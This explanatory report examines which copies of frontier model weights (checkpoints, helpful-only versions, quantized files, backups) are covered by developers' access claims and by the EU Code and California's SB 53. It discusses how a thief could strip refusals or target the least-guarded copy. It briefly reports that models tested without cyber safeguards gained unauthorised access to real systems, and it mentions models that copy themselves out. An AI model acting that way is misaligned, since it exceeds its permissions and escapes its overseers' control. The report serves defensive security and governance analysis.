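# Which copies of a frontier AI model are covered by claims about who can access its weights

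## How one trained model becomes many copies

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how the weights are combined, make up the model, and anyone who has both can run or alter it without the developer. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models of the day) private and sell use of the models over the internet. They also make public statements, called access claims, about who can reach the weights and under what controls.

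By the time a model reaches customers, its developer has saved it at many points in training, made altered versions for testing, compressed it to make it cheaper to run, backed it up and sent it to data centres that other companies own. Readers can easily take an access claim to be about a single object, but its usefulness depends on which of these copies it covers.

### Why a thief needs only one copy

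The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on protecting weights because they hold the result of all the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. A rival would need all of these inputs to reproduce the weights, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Two papers from 2026 show that the gap has not closed. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while *CloakLM*, a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the machines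 that serve them, calls the marginal cost of reusing a stolen model negligible.

A thief can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Some are refusals trained into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the modified model. Others are separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs, which a thief does not have to run. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the main reason for guarding weights is that nobody monitors the model on outside hardware, and a user can keep asking for as long as it takes.

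Files can be copied perfectly, so one stolen copy can supply any number of users, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

RAND found at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, presumably because it does not count leaks as thefts. Neither count is strong evidence of how often well-resourced attackers have stolen weights, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

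### Weight access and query access

Almost everyone who uses a frontier model has query access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot reach the server that holds the weights. Weight access is the ability to read or copy the weights themselves. Some outside researchers have an intermediate level called deep access, such as a view of the model's internal activations. OpenAI made this distinction between query and weight access in an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that it gave third parties access through an API, an interface that lets one program send queries to another.

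A developer can revoke query access, but not a copy of the weights that someone else holds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model without permission, and that Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning of it, with no weights taken. Query access can still expose some of a model's weights or capabilities, though not the complete weight file. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary API queries to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix. Distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs, passes on capabilities without transferring any weights.

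### From pretraining to product

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Pretraining runs on thousands of processors at once, and multiple copies exist from the start. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, explains that developers commonly replicate the model so that different groups of processors can work through different batches of data. Developers may also split the weights into shards across many processors, so a single "copy" can be a large set of files or memory regions, each holding only part of the weights.

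The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a stored copy of the weights at one moment, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on writing checkpoints faster, lists what else goes into them: the internal state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the position in the training data and the schedule for the size of the adjustments. Some checkpoints hold only the weights, which are enough to run the model but not to continue training exactly where it stopped.

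The next stage is post-training, which is further training on smaller and more selective data. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. A helpful-only version follows even dangerous instructions, which lets testers measure what the model could do if misused. It has its own weights, and someone who stole them would have no safeguards to remove.

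Product names don't reliably show how many sets of weights exist. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, which are stricter for Fable, the version on general sale. The same is true of their successors, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Copies of a single set of weights may also be stored in many places.

Developers copy a model's weights to many places in order to serve it, which means answering customers' queries. Before distributing the model, they often quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that it takes less memory, though this slightly lowers its quality. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, whereas serving has to spread over rented processors, shared data centres and several regions, with the same weights staying in place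 through millions of requests.

The last group is copies that are easy to overlook, including deliberate backups. RAND adds local copies made by research teams, checkpoints left over from training, and temporary copies that researchers never deleted. The security team may guard these less well than the main copy or may not know they exist. RAND's examples come from other kinds of data. Attackers reached Uber's user records through backups in a less secure environment, and a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held records on 17.5 million people. These cases show how extra copies escape attention, but not how often this happens with weights.

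### A model with one trillion parameters

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. The smaller size is realistic for a serving copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites RAND's remark that developers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of full size.

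A checkpoint that can resume training is much larger. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, each as a 32-bit number of 4 bytes. Next to them sits a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits. The standard accounting goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into memory, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises it per parameter:

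- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the signal that tells the optimizer which way to adjust it
- 4 bytes for the master copy
- 8 bytes for the two running averages

Training therefore holds 16 bytes per parameter in working memory. The checkpoint can omit the gradient, because the next batch of data produces a new one. That leaves 14 bytes per parameter, the figure both *FastPersist* and *TierCheck* give, or 14 TB for the example model. A developer can also leave out the 16-bit weights and recreate them by rounding the master copy, which reduces the checkpoint to 12 TB. So 12 to 14 TB is a fair range for the standard method, though newer methods need less. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for example, cuts checkpoint sizes by more than half.

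*DataStates-LLM* (2026), another paper on checkpointing, stresses that training cannot restart properly without the optimizer state. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need that state and could leave 12 of the 14 TB behind.

Larger files take longer to steal. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and hopes eventually to make the limits low enough that it would detect a theft before the transfer finished. If an intruder could send out one megabyte per second unnoticed, stealing the 16-bit weights would take about 23 days, while stealing a 4-bit serving copy, the most widely distributed kind, would take less than 6.

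The following inventory is invented for the example model. The kinds of copy are meant to be plausible, but a real developer's numbers could be several times larger or smaller.

| Kind of copy | Location | Number | Size of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining checkpoints with optimizer state | Training cluster | 12 | 14 TB |
| Post-training snapshots, weights only | Research storage | 10 | 2 TB |
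| Helpful-only versions | Safety-testing storage | 2 | 2 TB |
| Fine-tuned versions from internal experiments | Researchers' directories | 12 | 2 TB |
| Final weights | Main weight store | 1 | 2 TB |
| Backups of the final weights | Second site | 2 | 2 TB |
| Quantized serving files | Eight regions, owned and rented data centres | 8 | 0.5 TB |
| Quantized files for resale by a cloud company | The cloud company's data centres | 2 | 0.5 TB |
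| Quantized file for use on site | An outside organisation's own hardware | 1 | 0.5 TB |
| **All stored copies** | | **50** | **227.5 TB in total** |
| Running copies in processor memory | Wherever the model answers queries | 450 | 0.5 TB |

In the inventory, the final weights, which most people would call "the model", are one copy in 50. The pretraining checkpoints take up about three quarters of the storage, and no customer uses them. RAND names five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, the public API and the premises of other organisations. The inventory has copies in all five if some of the 450 running copies serve the developer's own staff.

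Running copies should count even though they vanish when the machine restarts, because they can be read until then. RAND mentions LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024, which let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights.

### The arithmetic of many copies

A risk of theft that looks negligible for one copy becomes substantial over a few hundred. If each copy had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that none of *n* copies is stolen would be 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is stolen would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 4.9% for the 50 stored copies and about 39% for all 500. The 0.1% is invented, like the inventory, because there are no confirmed thefts on record from which to estimate a real rate.

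It is unrealistic to treat the copies' risks as independent, because copies share their defences. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. A flaw in a system like this could expose every copy it protects on the same day. Thefts would then be clustered, with many copies lost in a bad year and none in most years. If each copy's annual risk stays at 0.1%, clustering lowers the chance of any theft in a given year. If half of each copy's risk came from one shared weakness, that chance would fall from 4.9% to about 2.5% for 50 copies, and from 39% to about 22% for 500. If all of the risk came from that weakness, the chance would be 0.1% however many copies there were. (An attacker who stops after the first success has the opposite effect, but can't raise the chance above the sum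 of the individual risks, which is 5% for 50 copies and 50% for 500.) The 450 running copies use the same software and the same few files, so treating their risks as independent greatly overstates the danger.

Losing 50 copies of a model to a thief is hardly worse than losing one, since the first copy already gives the thief the model. This favours keeping copies together behind one strong set of controls. RAND recommends centralizing all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, as a precondition for many other protections. This advice holds only if the shared system is not itself the weak point.

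The assumption that every copy carries the same 0.1% chance of theft errs in the opposite direction, and probably by more. Suppose 49 of the stored copies keep that figure, but the last one, a forgotten checkpoint on a research server, has a 5% chance of theft. The total risk rises from 4.9% to about 9.5%, and over half of it comes from that one file. Attackers also do not pick copies at random. They can try one after another and look for the least guarded, and the chance that some attempt succeeds rises with the number of attempts. A developer that calculates its risk from a list of known copies leaves out the forgotten checkpoint.

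## What developers' statements about weight access cover

### The argument behind an access claim

Developers publish access claims to reassure people that theft is unlikely. They rarely write out the reasoning in between, but it needs four premises:

1. The claim covers every copy that matters, meaning every copy that would give a thief the model's dangerous capabilities.
2. The same controls apply to each of those copies.
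3. The controls stop the relevant attackers.
4. Whatever the claim leaves out is harmless.

One full-strength checkpoint in a researcher's directory that no rule covers is enough to refute the premise about coverage, even if nobody steals it. The premise of uniform control is false if one covered copy is easier to reach than the others, for example because an administrator at one data centre can approve their own request. A theft would refute the premise about attackers, as would a test in which hired intruders with a criminal gang's resources got the weights out. To refute the last premise, a critic has to show that a kind of copy, a kind of attacker or a period of time that the claim leaves out could lead to damage.

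The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who is 90% confident in each premise should be between 60% and 90% confident that all four hold, depending on how much the premises tend to fail together. If they are independent, the figure is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any premise is false, the access claim is no longer a good reason to think theft unlikely, though theft may still be unlikely.

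Whether the premises hold depends on which objects a text covers, where, against whom, and from when until when.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated when it launched Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic defines the protected asset as model weights. Taken literally, this includes checkpoints, quantized files and fine-tuned versions, since all of them consist of weights. But the standard takes effect when "a model" must meet it, and Anthropic decides that by testing particular models. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may never be tested. Anthropic's report mentions neither checkpoints nor quantized versions, so it is unclear whether "a model" includes them.

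Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. Access to weights needs a second person's approval and expires automatically. Other controls include approved-software lists for employees' machines, extra review of changes to sensitive code, and decoys that reveal intruders. The limits on outgoing data apply to the secure environments where weights are kept, so they don't protect a copy stored elsewhere. Only one sentence in the report specifically addresses copies. It is part of the older, weaker ASL-2 standard and calls for strict protocols to regulate copies of weights on company networks and confine them to approved systems. ASL-3 builds on ASL-2, so the rule presumably carried over.

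Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so the controls did not apply uniformly in May 2025. Any large organisation's security has exceptions, and Anthropic deserves some credit for mentioning its own, but it did not say whether any of them concerned weights.

Anthropic requires "equivalent" controls for copies on other companies' systems. Its list of controls includes multi-factor authentication, audit logs, penetration testing, protection against insiders and approval before a model is deployed, but not limits on outgoing data or lists of approved software. The list isn't exhaustive, so partners may have to provide those too. Anthropic does not explain how it decides whether different controls are equivalent.

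The report is much more exact about attackers. ASL-3 is meant to stop activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It is not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable resources. It also covers only "basic" insiders, defined as those without access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard. (Critics dispute how this definition applies to the staff of cloud companies.)

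The two-party approval system therefore applies to the same people the standard leaves out of its list of attackers. It still makes it harder for one employee to act alone or for an outsider to get far with one stolen account. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop a determined employee who is allowed to request the weights.

The report doesn't give the date on which the ASL-3 controls were first applied to the Opus 4 weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as part of the model's launch, after the weights had already been through training and testing. Anthropic reserves the right to turn the measures off if it later finds that a model falls below the capability threshold.

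### Why Anthropic leaves some attackers out

The 2025 standard excluded the strongest outside attackers because its developer expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is an argument for the fourth premise: a state weapons programme gains little from a model that mainly helps novices.

In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic gave a different reason for excluding insiders. The threat was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much. This argument is weaker than the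 one about states, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. Having few potential leakers makes a leak less likely but does not limit the damage it would do.

By February 2026 Anthropic was giving another reason for keeping sophisticated insiders and highly capable state attackers out of scope. Its *Risk Report* (2026) says that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true, but only the earlier one supports the conclusion that theft by these attackers would be harmless.

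The February report is also less clear than the 2025 standard about attacks by states. The 2025 standard covered untargeted state attacks. The report's overview of weight security describes a programme against "most non-state attackers", but another passage excludes only state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Untargeted state attacks may therefore still be in scope.

### What replaced the detailed standard

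Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained the ASL-3 Security Standard, which had separate criteria for threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and third-party environments. Version 3.0 (2026) removed the standard. Anthropic explained that lists of specific controls had proved "overly rigid" for future models, and that it preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

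In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It says the specifics may change but the measures will remain at least as robust. The policy links to the 2025 announcement for details of those protections. The new text does not include the old requirement to document how models meet the standard in a partner's environment.

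This promise appears in a table column that, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments elsewhere in the policy and related documents. The nearest full commitment is in the section on Risk Reports, the regular public assessments that version 3.0 introduced. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If Anthropic replaced two-party approval for research snapshots with closer monitoring, it could consider the new arrangement equally robust, and outsiders could not check.

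*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. That view is reasonable for the policy overall, but for weight security, version 3.0 replaced criteria that a reader could check one by one with Anthropic's own comparison of overall strength.

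The new promise is also narrower than readers may assume. The February Risk Report lists Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model sold through several clouds, as not requiring ASL-3 protection. The blogger thezvi, however, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that ASL-3 measures should continue to apply across Anthropic's models.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry than it promises itself, and states that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. For models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand standard operations by the most capable state attackers. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection even against insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

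### Storage rules and the scope of Risk Reports

The February report lists ten notable controls on weights. The most relevant to coverage is a technical block on writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Because the block is based on location, it can cover backups, snapshots and forgotten experiments without anyone having to list them, so it supports the premise about coverage better than a list of model names does. How well it works depends on whether the software can recognise a file as weights and whether the block applies everywhere copies could end up. None of the ten controls is a register of every place where weights are stored.

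Section 3.1 of version 3.4 (July) requires a Risk Report to cover all publicly deployed models. The report must also cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Version 3.0 (February) was broader and required coverage of internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. That included an internal model that was more dangerous only because it would help with weapons, which version 3.4 does not require a report to cover.

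Both versions apply to models in use. A checkpoint in storage is not deployed, publicly or internally, although a thief could run it. This scope suits a report on how models behave, but "all publicly deployed models" does not include every copy of their weights, which matters to a reader interested in theft.

Version 3.4 lets a report describe the position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The second Risk Report appeared in mid-August 2026 and, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, described the position on 15 July. Its scope included some internal models, such as "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

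The August report again listed ten weight-security controls. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them without saying which six. The summary also says Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is not equally mature. That makes it harder to believe that the same controls apply to every copy.

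### Which kinds of copy Anthropic names

The February report also lists the models that Anthropic serves, by category. The table compares the February report with the ASL-3 report and the current policy.

| Kind of copy | ASL-3 report (May 2025) | Policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report inventory (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training checkpoints | No mention | No mention | No mention |
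| Quantized versions | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Fine-tuned versions | Fine-tuning as a service, not as stored weights | Modified weights as a danger, in advice to the industry | A category of their own |
| Distilled models | No mention | A commitment dropped in 2024, in the changelog | No mention |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Possible for trusted users, under other controls | Exemptions from filters for trusted users | Claude Gov, for national security customers |
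| Internal-only models | No mention | Some, in Risk Reports | A category of their own |
| Copies on partners' systems | "Equivalent" controls | Review of deployment contracts, but no security rule | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds |

The inventory comes closest to a list of derivatives, but it was compiled to assess how models behave and how people use them. It notes that Claude Gov runs in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds and refuses fewer requests related to national security, and that Anthropic had not evaluated the alignment of the other fine-tuned models. It gives no security level for Claude Gov, the fine-tuned models or the internal ones. These models may well have the same protection as the models they derive from, but the inventory doesn't show whether they do.

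### The other developers

OpenAI's main text is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to track capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework applies to frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance capabilities, and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Changes such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can trigger a new assessment. OpenAI names derivatives and internal systems as reasons to evaluate a model again, but naming a distilled model for this purpose does not establish who can access its weights.

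OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less explicit than Anthropic's policy about attackers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, asks OpenAI to specify which attackers it does and doesn't plan to withstand, as Anthropic's policy does. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell whether a theft means the controls failed or came from an attacker they were never meant to stop.

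In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on managing security risk. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. In 2023 OpenAI told VentureBeat that it kept proprietary weights within OpenAI and Microsoft, but that statement describes only the arrangements at the time and includes no commitment about later ones.

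Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each of its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced these recommendations, it explained that anyone with the weights can remove most safeguards. The current version of the framework, 3.1, was published in April. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new, heightened "Security Level 2+" as an improvement, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

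In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects the remaining companies' passages on weight security. It found such measures in 11 published policies. The versions it compared date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their commitments since.

- Meta would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts.
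- Microsoft gives baseline protection to any model with early signs of dangerous capability and strengthens it as the assessed risk rises.
- Amazon adds security measures once a model reaches a critical capability threshold, to keep unauthorised people away from both its weights and its guardrails.
- xAI aims to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor.

Of the four passages, Meta's comes closest to directly stating who can access the weights, and only xAI's names an attacker. None of the passages distinguishes between a checkpoint, a serving file and a backup.

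Frameworks that tie protection to capability have a timing problem. A developer learns that a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, and by then it has already made checkpoints, backups and experimental versions under weaker rules. If the developer strengthens controls only on the tested model, those copies keep their weaker protection. Microsoft's baseline reduces this problem by starting earlier. An explicit rule that upgrades also apply to existing copies would address it directly.

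### Omissions, exclusions and secrecy

Anthropic names and defines the sophisticated insiders it excludes, and gives a reason that critics can dispute. It also gave a reason in October 2024 when it dropped a commitment to guard ASL-2 models against distillation, saying that the models stored at that level had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. This exclusion is justified only if that assessment is correct, and a more capable model stored at the same level would weaken the justification.

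Anthropic neither includes nor excludes training checkpoints by name. It may regard "model weights" as already covering them, or its policy may have a gap, so the published wording doesn't show whether checkpoints are protected. Versions left out of a policy could still cause harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that models running without cyber safeguards for testing had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

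Developers have reasons for publishing little. On its policy's change-tracking page, Anthropic (2026) explains that it described its planned ASL-3 controls only at a high level to avoid compromising its defences, and it called those plans non-binding. Version 3.4 of the policy allows Anthropic to redact a Risk Report for reasons of legal obligation, intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. Anthropic must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text. External review is compulsory if a report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and its redactions would keep a reader from judging its conclusions. It is also compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, requests it, though that review may stay private.

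Security is a strong reason to withhold some details and a weak reason to withhold others. Attackers could use a list of exceptions to two-party approval to decide where to start, so Anthropic has good reason to withhold it. But they would learn almost nothing useful from a statement that the approval rule applies to pretraining checkpoints as well as released models. Making that statement would be a problem only for a developer that couldn't make it truthfully, so the absence of such statements is evidence of gaps. The evidence is mild because a careful developer also has a reason to avoid saying "every", since a single forgotten checkpoint would make the statement false.

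## What laws and codes require for copies of model weights

Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models commit to keeping a register of every place that holds their model weights, or to achieving the same result in another way. Anthropic's published controls do not include such a register. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover weight security more briefly and leave most of the detail to the developer.

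### The EU Code's registry of copies

The Code is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to secure those models. This category currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

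The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on weights. Meta announced that it would not sign, so it must show its compliance with the EU AI Act in another way.

Appendix 4.2 of the Code sets the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", where "parameters" means weights. It specifies a secure internal registry of those devices and locations as the method. A company may use a different method that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. The objective has no exception for backups, researchers' directories or other companies' data centres, which makes it much more explicit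 about coverage than any of the developers' own policies.

The Code does not specify what an entry should contain beyond the device or location, so a registry could list a storage server without showing how many versions of a model it holds. Because the Code uses the word "stored", only 50 of the copies held by the hypothetical developer described earlier clearly belong in the registry. The other 450 are running. Under separate provisions for weights in use, signatories should decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, authorise each person and program that can reach them and, "as appropriate", use confidential computing, which shields data inside the processor even from the machine's operator.

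Signatories should also set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. An alert can catch a new copy as it is made, while a registry compiled from staff's memories would miss it. Alerts do not find checkpoints copied before the alerts were set up.

Each signatory decides which attackers its controls should stop, but these must include insiders and outside teams of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code's definition of an insider threat extends to senior managers, research team members and models that copy themselves out. Anthropic signed the Code, yet its own standard leaves out "sophisticated" insiders. The two are compatible only if a company may satisfy the Code by guarding against some insiders and not others. The wording arguably allows this, because each company chooses which attackers to guard against. Two signatories could then keep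 equally complete registries while protecting the listed copies against different attackers.

### Which versions count as "the model"

Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. Which versions a rule covers depends on the context. In provisions on assessing and reducing risk, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, variants of these that have few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

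A helpful-only version of a company's best model is therefore covered, and so is a quantized file used to serve millions of customers. The glossary doesn't name training checkpoints, but it defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, so they aren't excluded. A checkpoint from the last days of training should count because it is nearly as dangerous as the finished model, but one from the first week probably doesn't because it adds almost nothing to the risk.

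Commitment 6, the part of the Code on security, applies throughout a model's life until its weights are available for public download or the company has securely deleted them. It still applies to a model withdrawn from sale if a backup remains. Companies may phase in the controls as a model's capabilities grow, so an early checkpoint can legitimately have weaker protection than the finished model. The Code has no explicit rule about later strengthening the protection of older copies.

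Read literally, the commitment ends when the weights are published, even if a thief publishes them. That makes sense if the published copy is identical to the company's, because there would be nothing left to protect. It makes less sense if the thief posted a heavily quantized version and the company still held the better original. Applying the rule to each version separately would avoid this problem, and the glossary's instruction to read "model" according to context allows it.

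### The exemption for weaker versions

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. The glossary specifies that "model" means a single version in comparisons like this one, so the company compares each version separately, and some versions can be exempt while others are still covered.

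The table below shows how this could work for one company, using invented scores and assuming that a single number can measure capability.

| Version | Score | Best downloadable model scores 70 | Best downloadable model scores 80 | Best downloadable model scores 89 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights | 90 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Helpful-only version | 90 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
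| Quantized serving file | 88 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Helpful-only version of last year's model | 78 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Small derivative | 65 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Early checkpoint | 40 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

As downloadable models improve, more versions become permanently exempt. The quantized file, which has the most copies in the most places, becomes exempt before the final weights do because quantization lowers its score by two points.

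Exempt versions do not have to be in the registry, so a signatory could leave out half of the versions in the table and the registry would still be complete by the Code's standard. Signatories must keep track of key decisions about reducing risk and show them to the AI Office on request. That should include a decision to treat a version as exempt, but a company does not have to announce it.

The exemption is harder to apply when a checkpoint is worse than a downloadable model at most tasks but better at virology. If "inferior" means inferior in every respect, the checkpoint stays covered, and if it means inferior overall, the checkpoint is exempt. Elsewhere, the Code sets a more precise test. Before a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, it has to compare them on benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, with a safety margin for uncertainty.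 The Code does not apply that test to the security exemption. Using it there would be the cautious reading, and it would keep the virology checkpoint covered.

A thief may also gain more from a checkpoint than its current capability suggests. A half-trained checkpoint with its optimizer state may be weaker than the best downloadable model today, but a well-funded thief could finish the training run. The thief could instead continue training the downloadable model, so the checkpoint is only worth stealing if it has more room to improve, as it might if the model is much larger or better designed.

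### Versions without refusals

The exemption refers only to capabilities. The Code treats a model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and its safeguards separately, so on a plain reading, a helpful-only version's lack of refusals doesn't affect whether it is exempt. A company's newest helpful-only version stays covered because it is at least as capable as the version on sale. Last year's helpful-only version becomes exempt as soon as a more capable model is available for download.

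The usual defence of this result, that anyone can strip the refusals from a downloadable model and get something like a helpful-only version, fails if the publisher made the model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. The Code lists this method among its examples of safety measures. Stripping the refusals would not restore the missing knowledge, which a stolen helpful-only version might still have. This is another reason to compare dangerous capabilities separately from general ones.

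A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will score badly on a test of weapons knowledge, so a company that tested only this version could wrongly conclude that all versions were inferior. The version-by-version rule requires the company to judge the helpful-only version on its own results.

### "Unreleased" weights of a model on sale

The registry requirement appears under the heading "Protection of unreleased model parameters", but the glossary does not define "unreleased". If "released" meant put on the market, the requirement would stop applying at launch to every model sold through an API, even though customers never receive the weights.

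Given the rest of the Code, however, "unreleased" is better read as meaning that the public cannot yet download the weights. The heading is about parameters, and Commitment 6 applies until those parameters are downloadable or deleted. Another provision on "unreleased" parameters recommends limiting the rate of output from interfaces that have access to them, which would be odd if the rules stopped applying once customers could use the model. On this reading, a copy on a cloud company's servers or on one customer's own hardware would still be unreleased.

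### Securing weights under the state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require any specific control, such as a registry or encryption, and the developer can choose which attackers to guard against.

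SB 53 is weaker than the Code on substance but may do more to make access claims reliable. It prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*. A developer that stated in its framework that all weights require two-party approval, while knowingly exempting its research checkpoints, would risk a penalty. One that described its controls vaguely would face much less risk, so the law gives developers a reason to publish less detail.

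SB 53 does not define "unreleased" either. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available to third parties for use, but its weight-security provision does not use that word. This suggests that, as in the EU, the weights of a model sold through an API still count as unreleased.

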